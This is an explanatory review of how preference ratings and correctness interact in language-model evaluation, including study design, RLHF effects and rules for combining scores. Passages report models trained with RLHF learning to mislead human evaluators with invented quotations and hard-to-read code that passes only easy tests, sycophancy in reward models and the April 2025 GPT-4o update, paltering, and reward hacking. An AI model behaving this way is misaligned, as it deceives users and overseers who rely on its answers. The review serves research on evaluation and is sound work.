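Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised both ratings by more than two points, whether or not the answer was true. When the response already had sources, an explanation added only 1 to 1.5 points. Correct answers scored clearly higher than incorrect ones only when the response included sources. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the responses with sources, but some reported changing their answer when the sources contradicted the model. The researchers had asked a search engine to justify each answer, so the links for true and false answers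 also differed. This difference may have helped participants recognize some of the false answers.

The researchers chose the questions because most people in a pilot study got them wrong, so many of the false answers probably seemed more plausible than the true ones. The experiment therefore shows that correctness can fail to raise a rating when readers have no good way to recognise it, not that people are indifferent to truth.

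Suppose readers notice an error with probability d, and an error lowers their helpfulness rating by D points if they notice it and by nothing if they don't. Inserting an error then lowers the rating by d × D points on average. The programmers studied by Kabir and colleagues didn't notice that 39% of the incorrect answers were wrong. If they took three points off each answer they noticed was wrong, incorrect answers would lose 0.61 × 3 points on average, or about 1.8. If readers noticed no errors, inserting them would have no effect on ratings, however much the readers cared about accuracy.

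Other experiments change correctness together with something else, or change only part of the answer. In one experiment from *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people each made five choices between a falsehood and an uninformative truth, and they chose the falsehood 68% of the time. Chance can't explain this result, even if each person's five choices count as one. But the falsehood was also more informative, so people may have just wanted an answer with some content. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), 99 people rated several kinds of response, one of which gave a deliberately false explanation of why the model had made its suggestion. Ratings of usefulness and trust didn't differ significantly between the kinds, but many differences appeared when people ranked them. Experiments that collect only ratings may therefore miss effects that a direct comparison would reveal.

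### A more conclusive experiment

The ideal test would insert one error into a correct answer and leave everything else alone. This is hard to do. Changing a sign in the second line of a proof, for example, makes the later lines wrong too, and recalculating them changes more of the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect rewrites of this kind intractable, and instead uses a language model to change one quality of an answer while altering the others as little as possible.

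Researchers then have to check what the rewriting changed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two AI judges, which score each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how well it makes the intended change and preserves the rest. It also includes untargeted edits for comparison. An experiment on errors could similarly give some readers a reworded answer with the same mathematics, to measure how much rewording alone affects ratings.

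The kind of error also matters. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) sorts its answers into five levels, from unaltered to most severely altered, and had two evaluators compare model-made errors with expert-made ones without knowing which were which. This check is necessary because earlier work had found that the two kinds differ systematically. If inserted errors are easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, the experiment will exaggerate how strongly people react to errors in ordinary use.

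Having different people score correctness and helpfulness would prevent one person's overall impression from affecting both scores. It wouldn't remove every halo effect, because the same fluent style can impress both raters. In the earlier example with r = 0.52, suppose half the variance of b comes from style that affects everyone and half from the individual rater. Using separate raters would then reduce r to 0.26. Comparing two versions of an answer written in the same style, one with an inserted error, would remove the remaining effect of style. In the example, the error changes T but not b, so the average helpfulness score would stay the same. If the score fell in an actual comparison, correctness would have an effect of its own.

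The researchers should also check the correctness of both versions themselves, with a reference proof or a proof checker, and compare them within the same problem and model. They could then tell a random half of the readers where the error is. This would let them measure how much errors lower ratings in ordinary use and how much more they lower ratings when readers know about them. A large difference would mean that people value correctness but often miss errors.

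Such an experiment would need many more volunteers than CheckMate had. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, researchers would need about 180 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. They would need fewer people if each person rated several answers, some with errors and some without. A brief literature search found no experiment that did all of this with mathematical answers.

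Even this experiment would measure only perceived helpfulness. To find out whether errors make answers less useful in practice, researchers would have to give the two versions to students who can't yet solve the problem and count how many finish the proof. An answer like the one that named the Rank-Nullity Theorem might do better on that test than we'd expect from its correctness score, or worse than we'd expect from its helpfulness score.

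## Does the correlation survive when models are trained on preferences?

A correlation between ratings and correctness in existing answers may not hold for the new answers a model writes after RLHF. This training leads the model to write answers that earn higher ratings, and people may like them better even if they are no more accurate. In the best-known experiment on this problem, people approved more of a model's answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Other researchers have found serious faults in part of that experiment, but tests of reward models and the history of commercial releases also give reasons for concern.

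### From votes to a trained model

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's votes, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model then scores the language model's answers to new requests. People never read most of these answers, so a bad answer may get a high score without anyone noticing.

Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

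(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of training. When β is 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the highest-scoring answers crowd out the rest.

Suppose that fixing an error raises an answer's reward by 0.3, while a more confident tone raises it by 0.4. If half of the existing answers are correct, half are confident, and the two qualities are unrelated, then correctness and reward correlate at 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.6. A model can sound confident on any request, but it may be unable to find the error on a hard one. In that case, training mainly changes the tone. If every answer became confident, the average reward would rise by 0.2 even if the model fixed no errors.

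The two qualities can also conflict. Suppose a model answers a hard question with a cautious, correct answer half the time (reward 0.3) and a confident, wrong one the other half (reward 0.4). Raters comparing the two would choose the wrong answer 52.5% of the time, and it would take well over a thousand votes to tell that from a coin toss. By the formula above, though, the trained model would give the wrong answer 73% of the time at β = 10 and 95% of the time at β = 30.

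Shapira and colleagues also show that light training changes a property of the answers, such as correctness, by roughly β times the covariance between that property and the reward among the original model's answers to the same request. A positive correlation within requests therefore predicts that light training will make answers more accurate. CheckMate's correlation of 0.83 pooled answers to many different requests, so it isn't quite the within-request figure a developer would need.

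The stronger the training, the more its result depends on the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and have a reward of 1, 45% are wrong and have a reward of 0, and 5% are wrong but so persuasive that they have a reward of 2. Correctness and reward then have a correlation of 0.69. Training at β = 1 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 62%, but training at β = 3 lowers it to 33% because the persuasive wrong answers become more common. A developer who checked only the correlation, or only the early stages of training, would not have predicted this drop.

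Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on 30% to 40% of them. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

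### People with three or ten minutes to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training affects human judgements of correctness. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

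For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 using two reward models. One was general and came from Chatbot Arena votes. The other was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Passing all the tests correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

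The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training, and were paid more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
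|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

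Evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. The answers, however, had changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed all three of an evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was also wrong, though it passed 58.1% of the official tests. It was clearly written, and the evaluator spotted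 the missing condition by reading it.

Earlier experiments found that raters miss errors even in answers from models that weren't trained on preferences. Wen and colleagues' result is more worrying because raters missed a larger share of errors after this training, which selected the errors that people were least likely to catch.

### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the reading model had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues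 reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the text.

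Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply that appears with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They point out that common training software cuts long inputs, and that human raters with little time can't check a long source either. They now also call the study a "model organism", a deliberately simple case for examining a problem, but the original paper presented its methods as standard practice. The point about raters is partly persuasive, since people who rate answers about law or medicine often can't check them against the sources. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the passage from the model that had to write them.

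The critique does not undermine all of the findings. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have caught more errors in the repaired model's answers. In the programming task, the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, though its reward came from a small set of automatic tests rather than a model of human preference.

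The experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the reward model can check. Being right can be the easiest way to get a high reward when the reward model has access to the evidence, but without that access a persuasive argument gets as high a reward as a correct one.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar rise in misleading language after RLHF. More than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements). Because paltering doesn't require a false statement, this result is about honesty as much as accuracy.

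### Two releases in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

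OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. The model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the model. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had encouraged.

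The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the effects of each change. It also did not report a fall in accuracy on questions with known answers. The case shows that user approval diverged from what the developer considered good behaviour, a wider standard than correctness.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a request also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share any misconception in the request. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and Arena's votes come from the people who wrote the requests, while paid annotators often rate answers to other people's requests. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but it would help explain why a signal from users caused sycophancy that the main reward had prevented.

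The other case concerns Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then known, for an "experimental chat version" of the model. LMArena later explained that this version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its rules. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement.

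It also published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version. It came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

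Tuning for conversation evidently moved the model far up the leaderboard. These accounts don't compare the two versions' accuracy, so the higher-ranked one could have been more accurate, less accurate or about the same. But anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the advertised score would have relied on votes for another version's answers.

### Choosing a reward model

A developer can test a reward model before using it by checking how often it agrees with people's votes, or how often it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked which kind of test better predicts how well a language model performs after training.

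The preference test used 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes. The correctness test used questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models answered each question 32 times, and the test excluded questions that a model nearly always got right or wrong. All the answers in a comparison came from the same model, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger language model.

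They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), made the top-scoring answer more likely relative to another of the 16. Finally, Chatbot Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and some untrained models. In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model scored a correct answer higher than the incorrect answer it was paired with.

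| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

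Guessing would give 50%, so these reward models' scores were only weakly related to correctness when the answers came from the same source. Training Llama 3.1 8B with four of the nine also failed to raise its popularity rating above 1178, the rating of the untrained copy.

The best predictor of the final ratings was how often a reward model agreed with individual votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correctness tests predicted the ratings somewhat less well overall, and mathematics was the most useful of the five subjects. For the two columns above, the correlation is about 0.60. With nine models, the illustrative 95% intervals run from about 0.22 to 0.95 for the preference test and from about −0.10 to 0.90 for the correctness test, so the experiment can't really show which predicts better. Frick and colleagues also chose the preference test from many candidates after seeing the results,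 which tends to make the chosen test look better than it is.

Frick and colleagues judged the trained models by human votes. A test of agreement with voters has an advantage in predicting what voters will like, and the result doesn't show which reward model produces the most accurate answers. When the final ratings were adjusted for length and formatting, the correctness tests predicted them as well as before, but the preference tests did slightly worse, probably because they had partly captured voters' taste for style.

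### Rewarding checked answers

Where answers can be checked, a developer can reward correctness directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the model R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program compared the final result with the known solution or ran the code on test cases, and training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Apart from a small reward for using the right format, the score depended only on correctness, however confident the answer sounded. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

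But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, with examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made R1 slightly less accurate. DeepSeek also added a reward for helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the developer wants. The helpfulness reward came from a model trained on another AI model's choices between answers, not people's. DeepSeek had made sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall.

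Wen and colleagues found the same gap between being right and seeming right when they trained their own models on checked correctness. Accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training rewarded the reading model only for its choice of answer, not for its arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Training on correctness alone can therefore also weaken the correlation between ratings and correctness, because people may not recognise the correct answers it produces.

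Combining the two rewards is the obvious compromise. In the earlier example, a confident error had a reward of 0.4 and a cautious correct answer had 0.3. A bonus of 0.2 for passing a correctness check would raise the cautious answer to 0.5, above the error, and a confident correct answer would score highest. The bonus must be larger than the advantage that the most persuasive errors have over correct answers, and the check must be thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming reward also came from an automatic check, but it covered only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed those.

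Outside mathematics and programming, the check is less reliable. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines a preference-based reward with automatic checks of facts and of whether an answer follows instructions. The system did better than other reward models, but its average score on reward-model tests was only 72.5%. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy but did not test it. Using it would require detecting both that the user's belief is false and that the answer agrees with it.

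### Removing style from the preference data

Another approach is to keep training on preferences but avoid penalizing correct answers for their style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied models that had just learned new facts from a set of documents. To help a model recall those facts, one can train it to prefer a reference answer over its own. But in about two thirds of their pairs about the QuALITY stories, the model's own answer was also factually right and differed from the reference only in length or wording. Ordinary DPO makes such answers less likely, so it discourages correct knowledge along with an unwanted style.

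Their method uses an AI judge to check whether the rejected answer in each pair is factually wrong. If it is, training proceeds as usual. If only the style differs, the method swaps the two answers, so that training favours the rejected style. It weights the swapped pairs so that the opposing effects on style cancel. When a third of the pairs differ in fact, each swapped pair counts half as much as a normal one, because 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. Averaged over all pairs, style then has no effect at the start of training, and the factual differences remain.

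The table shows accuracy on questions about the stories, which the model had to answer from memory, and on AToKE, whose questions are about facts that changed over time, such as who held a position in a given year.

| Stage | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| After ordinary DPO | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| After style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Ordinary DPO made the models less accurate on both tests, while the corrected version made them more accurate. On QuALITY, the contrast depends partly on the settings. With better-tuned settings, ordinary DPO reached 56.5%, about the same as no preference training, and a version that corrected only for length reached 57.3%. The corrected method averaged 58.6% over three runs. The QuALITY figures come from the best point in each training run. The difference on AToKE is much larger. It comes from a single run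 per method, but two other base models showed the same pattern.

Yamamoto and Kawahara built the preference pairs automatically, without human votes. The cancellation assumes that preferred and rejected answers differ in style in roughly the same way throughout, but human votes are less consistent, since one voter rewards a long answer and the next a short one. The method also gets its information about correctness from the AI judge, which identifies the factually wrong answers, and not from the preferences. A developer would have no such judgement for a vote on an open-ended conversation, where even careful readers disagree about the facts or there are few facts to check.

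## How should an evaluation use the two ratings together?

An evaluation that collects both ratings should keep them separate and show how people voted when both answers were right, when only one was, and when neither was, because a single preference score or correlation hides these differences. The evaluator can then decide how much correctness should count, preferably by a rule chosen before anyone sees the answers.

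### Setting up the two ratings

Each rating needs a definition and a stated point of view. A preference question might be "Which answer would you rather have received?", which only the user can answer. A correctness question might be "Does the answer contain an error that changes its conclusion?", which an expert or a test can settle. The preference question shouldn't tell people to reward accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends scoring readability, relevance and faithfulness to the content independently. Similar official guidance, written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, appears in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and to measure its components separately.

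In a pilot study of a trip planner, a meal planner and a TV guide meant to avoid spoilers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), scored users' and expert annotators' assessments separately. Users rated the information on separate seven-point scales for helpfulness and accuracy, while annotators labelled the conversations. NIST converted the results to risk scores of up to 10, where higher is worse. When ordinary users tried the applications, the trip planner scored 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users, while the TV guide scored 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from users. Averaging the two groups' scores would have hidden these differences, though they may arise partly because the groups answered different questions.

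Before they see any answers, evaluators should also decide how to check correctness. For example, they need rules for valid methods that the answer key doesn't mention and for true statements that nobody asked for. An AI judge can check answers cheaply, but RAND, a research organisation, warns that existing AI judges can be biased and that their ratings can differ from experts', particularly in specialised scientific fields. The international network advises validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Human judgements of correctness need to come from people who know the subject.

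Different people should give the two ratings, to limit the halo effect. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) hid the models' identities, the automated scores and other people's ratings from its annotators. In one part of the study, three annotators scored the same 100 responses, which makes it possible to measure their agreement. In another part, annotators judged 30 pairs separately for overall quality and for following the instructions. But the same person gave both judgements on each pair, so a halo effect could still have linked them.

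Raters should also record how confident they are. Collins and colleagues asked raters, before they read an answer, whether they could solve the problem alone, which measures their background. Asking raters afterwards how sure they are of their correctness rating shows which ratings need a second check. A "can't tell" option also helps, because a form that allows only yes or no makes raters guess when they can't tell. When NIST's annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, 111 of their 741 initial responses were "unable to determine".

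### An example with 100 questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and one voter chooses between the two answers to each.

| Who is right | Questions | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Only A | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Only B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 54 |

B wins the vote 54 to 46, although A is right on 80 questions and B on only 70. Voters still tended to choose the correct answer when only one model was right, doing so on 20 of those 30 questions (14 for A and 6 for B). B's lead comes from the 60 questions that both models got right, where B received 12 more votes than A. On the other 40 questions, A leads 22 to 18.

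Which model wins overall depends on the mix of questions. A gets 70% of the votes when only A is right and 40% in every other group, so it would win if only A were right on more than a third of the questions. A harder set of questions could reverse the result, even if voters judged each kind of pair as before.

A correlation shows little of this pattern. Of the 150 correct answers in the example, 80 won their vote, and of the 50 incorrect ones, 20 did. The correlation between being correct and winning is only 0.12, compared with 0.33 on the 30 questions with exactly one correct answer. The first figure is lower because in most pairs the answers were both correct or both incorrect, so voters could not choose between them on correctness. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that voters hardly cared about correctness.

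*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real LMArena votes on 2,143 mathematics questions with definite answers. Both answers were right in 67% of the pairs, and only one was right in 23%. When only one was right, voters picked it 74% of the time, and their mistakes were mostly on complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and square roots. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. These figures imply that more than half of the votes with a winner came from pairs in which both answers were right.

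Jung and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference. That figure probably compares model averages, because the percentages above imply a correlation of only about 0.2 across individual answers. Two AI judges decided which answers were correct, and the researchers dropped the 23% of questions on which the judges disagreed. Those questions were probably harder to judge, so voters may have done worse on them too.

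A reader choosing a model should also check whether the rated questions resemble their own. About 30% of the requests in the full LMArena dataset concerned programming. The ranking of models for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. Three Claude models were in the top five for that category, but none of them was in the overall top 20. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the categories that matter to them.

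### When one rating is enough

Preference ratings alone are enough when there is no correct answer, as with a choice between two poems. Even then, there may be part of the task that evaluators can check, such as whether a requested sonnet has 14 lines.

Political and moral questions are harder to treat this way, because votes depend on the voters' own values. In 81 LMArena contests on disputed political or historical questions, one answer presented several viewpoints and the other took a side. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%, so voters showed no clear preference. A different group of voters might have preferred one kind of answer, so a ranking based on such votes is useful only to someone whose users resemble the voters.

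An evaluation can also use preference ratings to choose between answers that have all passed a correctness check. In the example, someone who expects only easy questions has some reason to choose model B, which won 36 of the 60 votes on questions that both models answered correctly. But people often pick a winner even when the answers hardly differ. The LMArena dataset contains more than 1,000 requests that are simple greetings, such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of them. Voters therefore need a tie option and clear instructions to use it.

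An evaluation can use correctness alone when nobody will read the answer. If a program takes a number from the model and passes it to another program, the wording around the number doesn't matter. The same is true of a small lemma that a proof checker has verified and that other formal proofs will use. Even then, correctness does little to distinguish models when they all get nearly every question right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look out for such "saturated" tests.

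### Combining the two scores

Most evaluations fall between these cases and need a way to combine the ratings. The main options are to count preference only for answers or models that pass a correctness threshold, or to take a weighted sum of the two scores. The table applies several rules to the 100-question example.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 46 | 54 | B |
| Correct answers only | 80 | 70 | A |
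| Wrong answers can't win, and votes decide when both are right | 44 | 46 | B |
| Models need 75% accuracy before votes count | Passes | Fails | A |
| 25% accuracy, 75% votes | 54.5 | 58 | B |
| 50% accuracy, 50% votes | 63 | 62 | A |

The case for a correctness threshold is strongest when an error makes the answer worthless or dangerous. A clear explanation doesn't make a wrong dose of medicine acceptable, and under a threshold a high preference rating can't make up for the mistake.

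However, a threshold rejects nearly correct answers along with nonsense. The flawed proof that named the Rank-Nullity Theorem would fail, though a student could learn from it. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since a model with 75% accuracy passes and one with 74% doesn't, even if the difference is due to chance. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to individual answers or whole models. In the example, applying it to whole models excludes B, but applying it to each answer leaves B narrowly ahead, because B's advantage on the questions both models got right outweighs the votes it loses for wrong answers.

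A weighted score keeps more information. It can give partial credit for a small error, and it lets an evaluator weight correctness three times as heavily in a medical tool as in a travel guide. But someone has to choose the weight, and that choice can determine the winner. In the example, A leads only if accuracy counts for more than 44% of the total. At 25%, the default for factual accuracy on Arena's factuality leaderboard, B leads.

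Combining accuracy and vote share with weights also counts some of the accuracy twice, because votes already depend partly on correctness. Voters favoured the right answer 20 times out of 30, so the real weight of accuracy is higher than the stated one. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the preference score only from questions that both models answered correctly. In the example, A would then have 80% for accuracy and 40% for preference, against 70% and 60% for B, and accuracy would need a weight above 67% for A to lead.

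NIST's pilot combined scores by averaging them or by taking the worst one. In its published examples, the score for tests with ordinary users is the average of the annotators' and users' scores, which is 4.29 for the TV guide. Each application's overall score is its worst score among three types of test. This works somewhat like a threshold, because a good result on one type of test can't make up for a bad result on another. According to NIST's presentation on the method, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, the official score is the whole tree of results, and the number at the top is one way to read it. Readers who disagree with a weight can use their own.

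No rule suits every purpose. A homework helper for students who can't check the answers should probably use a strict threshold, while a brainstorming tool for experts could use a weighted score. A newer draft from NIST also leaves such choices to the organisation doing the testing. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives a four-stage method for building a customised assessment and linking its data to the concepts of interest.

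### When the correctness score is wrong

Each of these rules relies on the correctness score, which can also be wrong. The blog post *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* describes a system whose answers an automated measure scored as 55% correct, although users preferred it more than 70% of the time. The measure compared each answer with a reference and counted any additional fact as a false positive. Suppose a reference contains two facts, and a measure like this scores the share of an answer's facts that appear in the reference. An answer with only those two facts would get 100%, while one that added three other true facts would get 40%.

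The developers replaced the measure with one that sorts answers into four groups: equivalent to an expert-approved answer, consistent with it but less complete, consistent with it but containing extra information, and in disagreement with it. Accuracy rose to 78%. The new measure is fairer to detailed answers, but an extra fact that doesn't contradict the reference can still be false, so someone has to check it separately.

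The original figures don't necessarily conflict, because accuracy describes one system, while a preference rate compares it with a rival. A system that is right 55% of the time could easily win 70% of votes against one that is right 30% of the time. The post recommends choosing the measure that best predicts user satisfaction, which is reasonable if the goal is to predict satisfaction. But if developers keep revising a correctness measure until it agrees with users, they can no longer use it to test whether users prefer correct answers.

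A correctness score can also overrate answers that include extra information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* scored answers to ambiguous questions by whether they covered what the user had in mind, and did not penalize length or other on-topic material. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from several versions of the film. The paper calls this a "shotgun" approach and acknowledges that its scoring rewards it. A user who wanted only the 1947 film would have to search the list for the right name.

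Proof checkers seem to avoid such problems, but most mathematical answers are in ordinary language and must be translated before a checker can process them. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate students' proofs into Lean, checks each step and reports the results in ordinary language. Experts reviewed its output on 137 proofs from 23 study sessions with students on a linear algebra course.

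The system mistranslated 22 of the 117 wrong steps, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean can't process such a statement, so the system revised it until Lean could, which corrected the student's mistake. An evaluator who saw only Lean's result could count a wrong step as right.

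LeanSide translates each formal statement back into ordinary language so that users can compare it with what they wrote. Participants agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps, so the comparison helps, but users still miss some mistranslations. An evaluator who uses a proof checker on a model's answers should have someone make the same comparison, especially for answers that pass.

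The system also rejected correct work, marking 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. Sometimes it lacked the lemmas to verify an unusual approach, and sometimes the student hadn't stated a matrix's dimensions, which a human reader would have inferred. The system rejected only about 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, but at that rate a correct six-step proof would fail about 22% of the time if errors were independent. Guo and colleagues chose fast, inexpensive models for classroom use and expect stronger ones to reject fewer correct steps.

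False rejections can change a ranking if they affect one model more than another. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of model A's correct answers because A uses unusual methods, but only 5% of model B's. A's score would fall from 80 to 64 and B's from 70 to 66.5, so B would appear more accurate. Evaluators can look for this by having experts review a random sample of rejected answers from each model.

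In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers and checked whether several automatic correctness measures agreed. Three measures seemed suitable for short answers, but correctness was much harder to determine for long ones. The paper treats this comparison, which used one evaluator and 50 pairs per dataset, as a sanity check.

### Ties and uncertainty

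That evaluator had no preference in 81% of the pairs from one set of science questions, and the comparison excluded those pairs. Excluding ties is common, but readers need to know how many there were. The clarification study does this well, reporting its 39 ties and a 95% interval of 59% to 82% alongside the 72% agreement between people and the AI judge (41 of 57 untied pairs).

People actively chose the higher-scoring answer in 43% of all 96 pairs. Counting each tie as half an agreement gives 63%. All three figures are accurate, so a report should specify which one it uses. The interval may be too narrow because it treats the 57 choices as independent, although they came from eight sets of 12 comparisons, each completed by one person.

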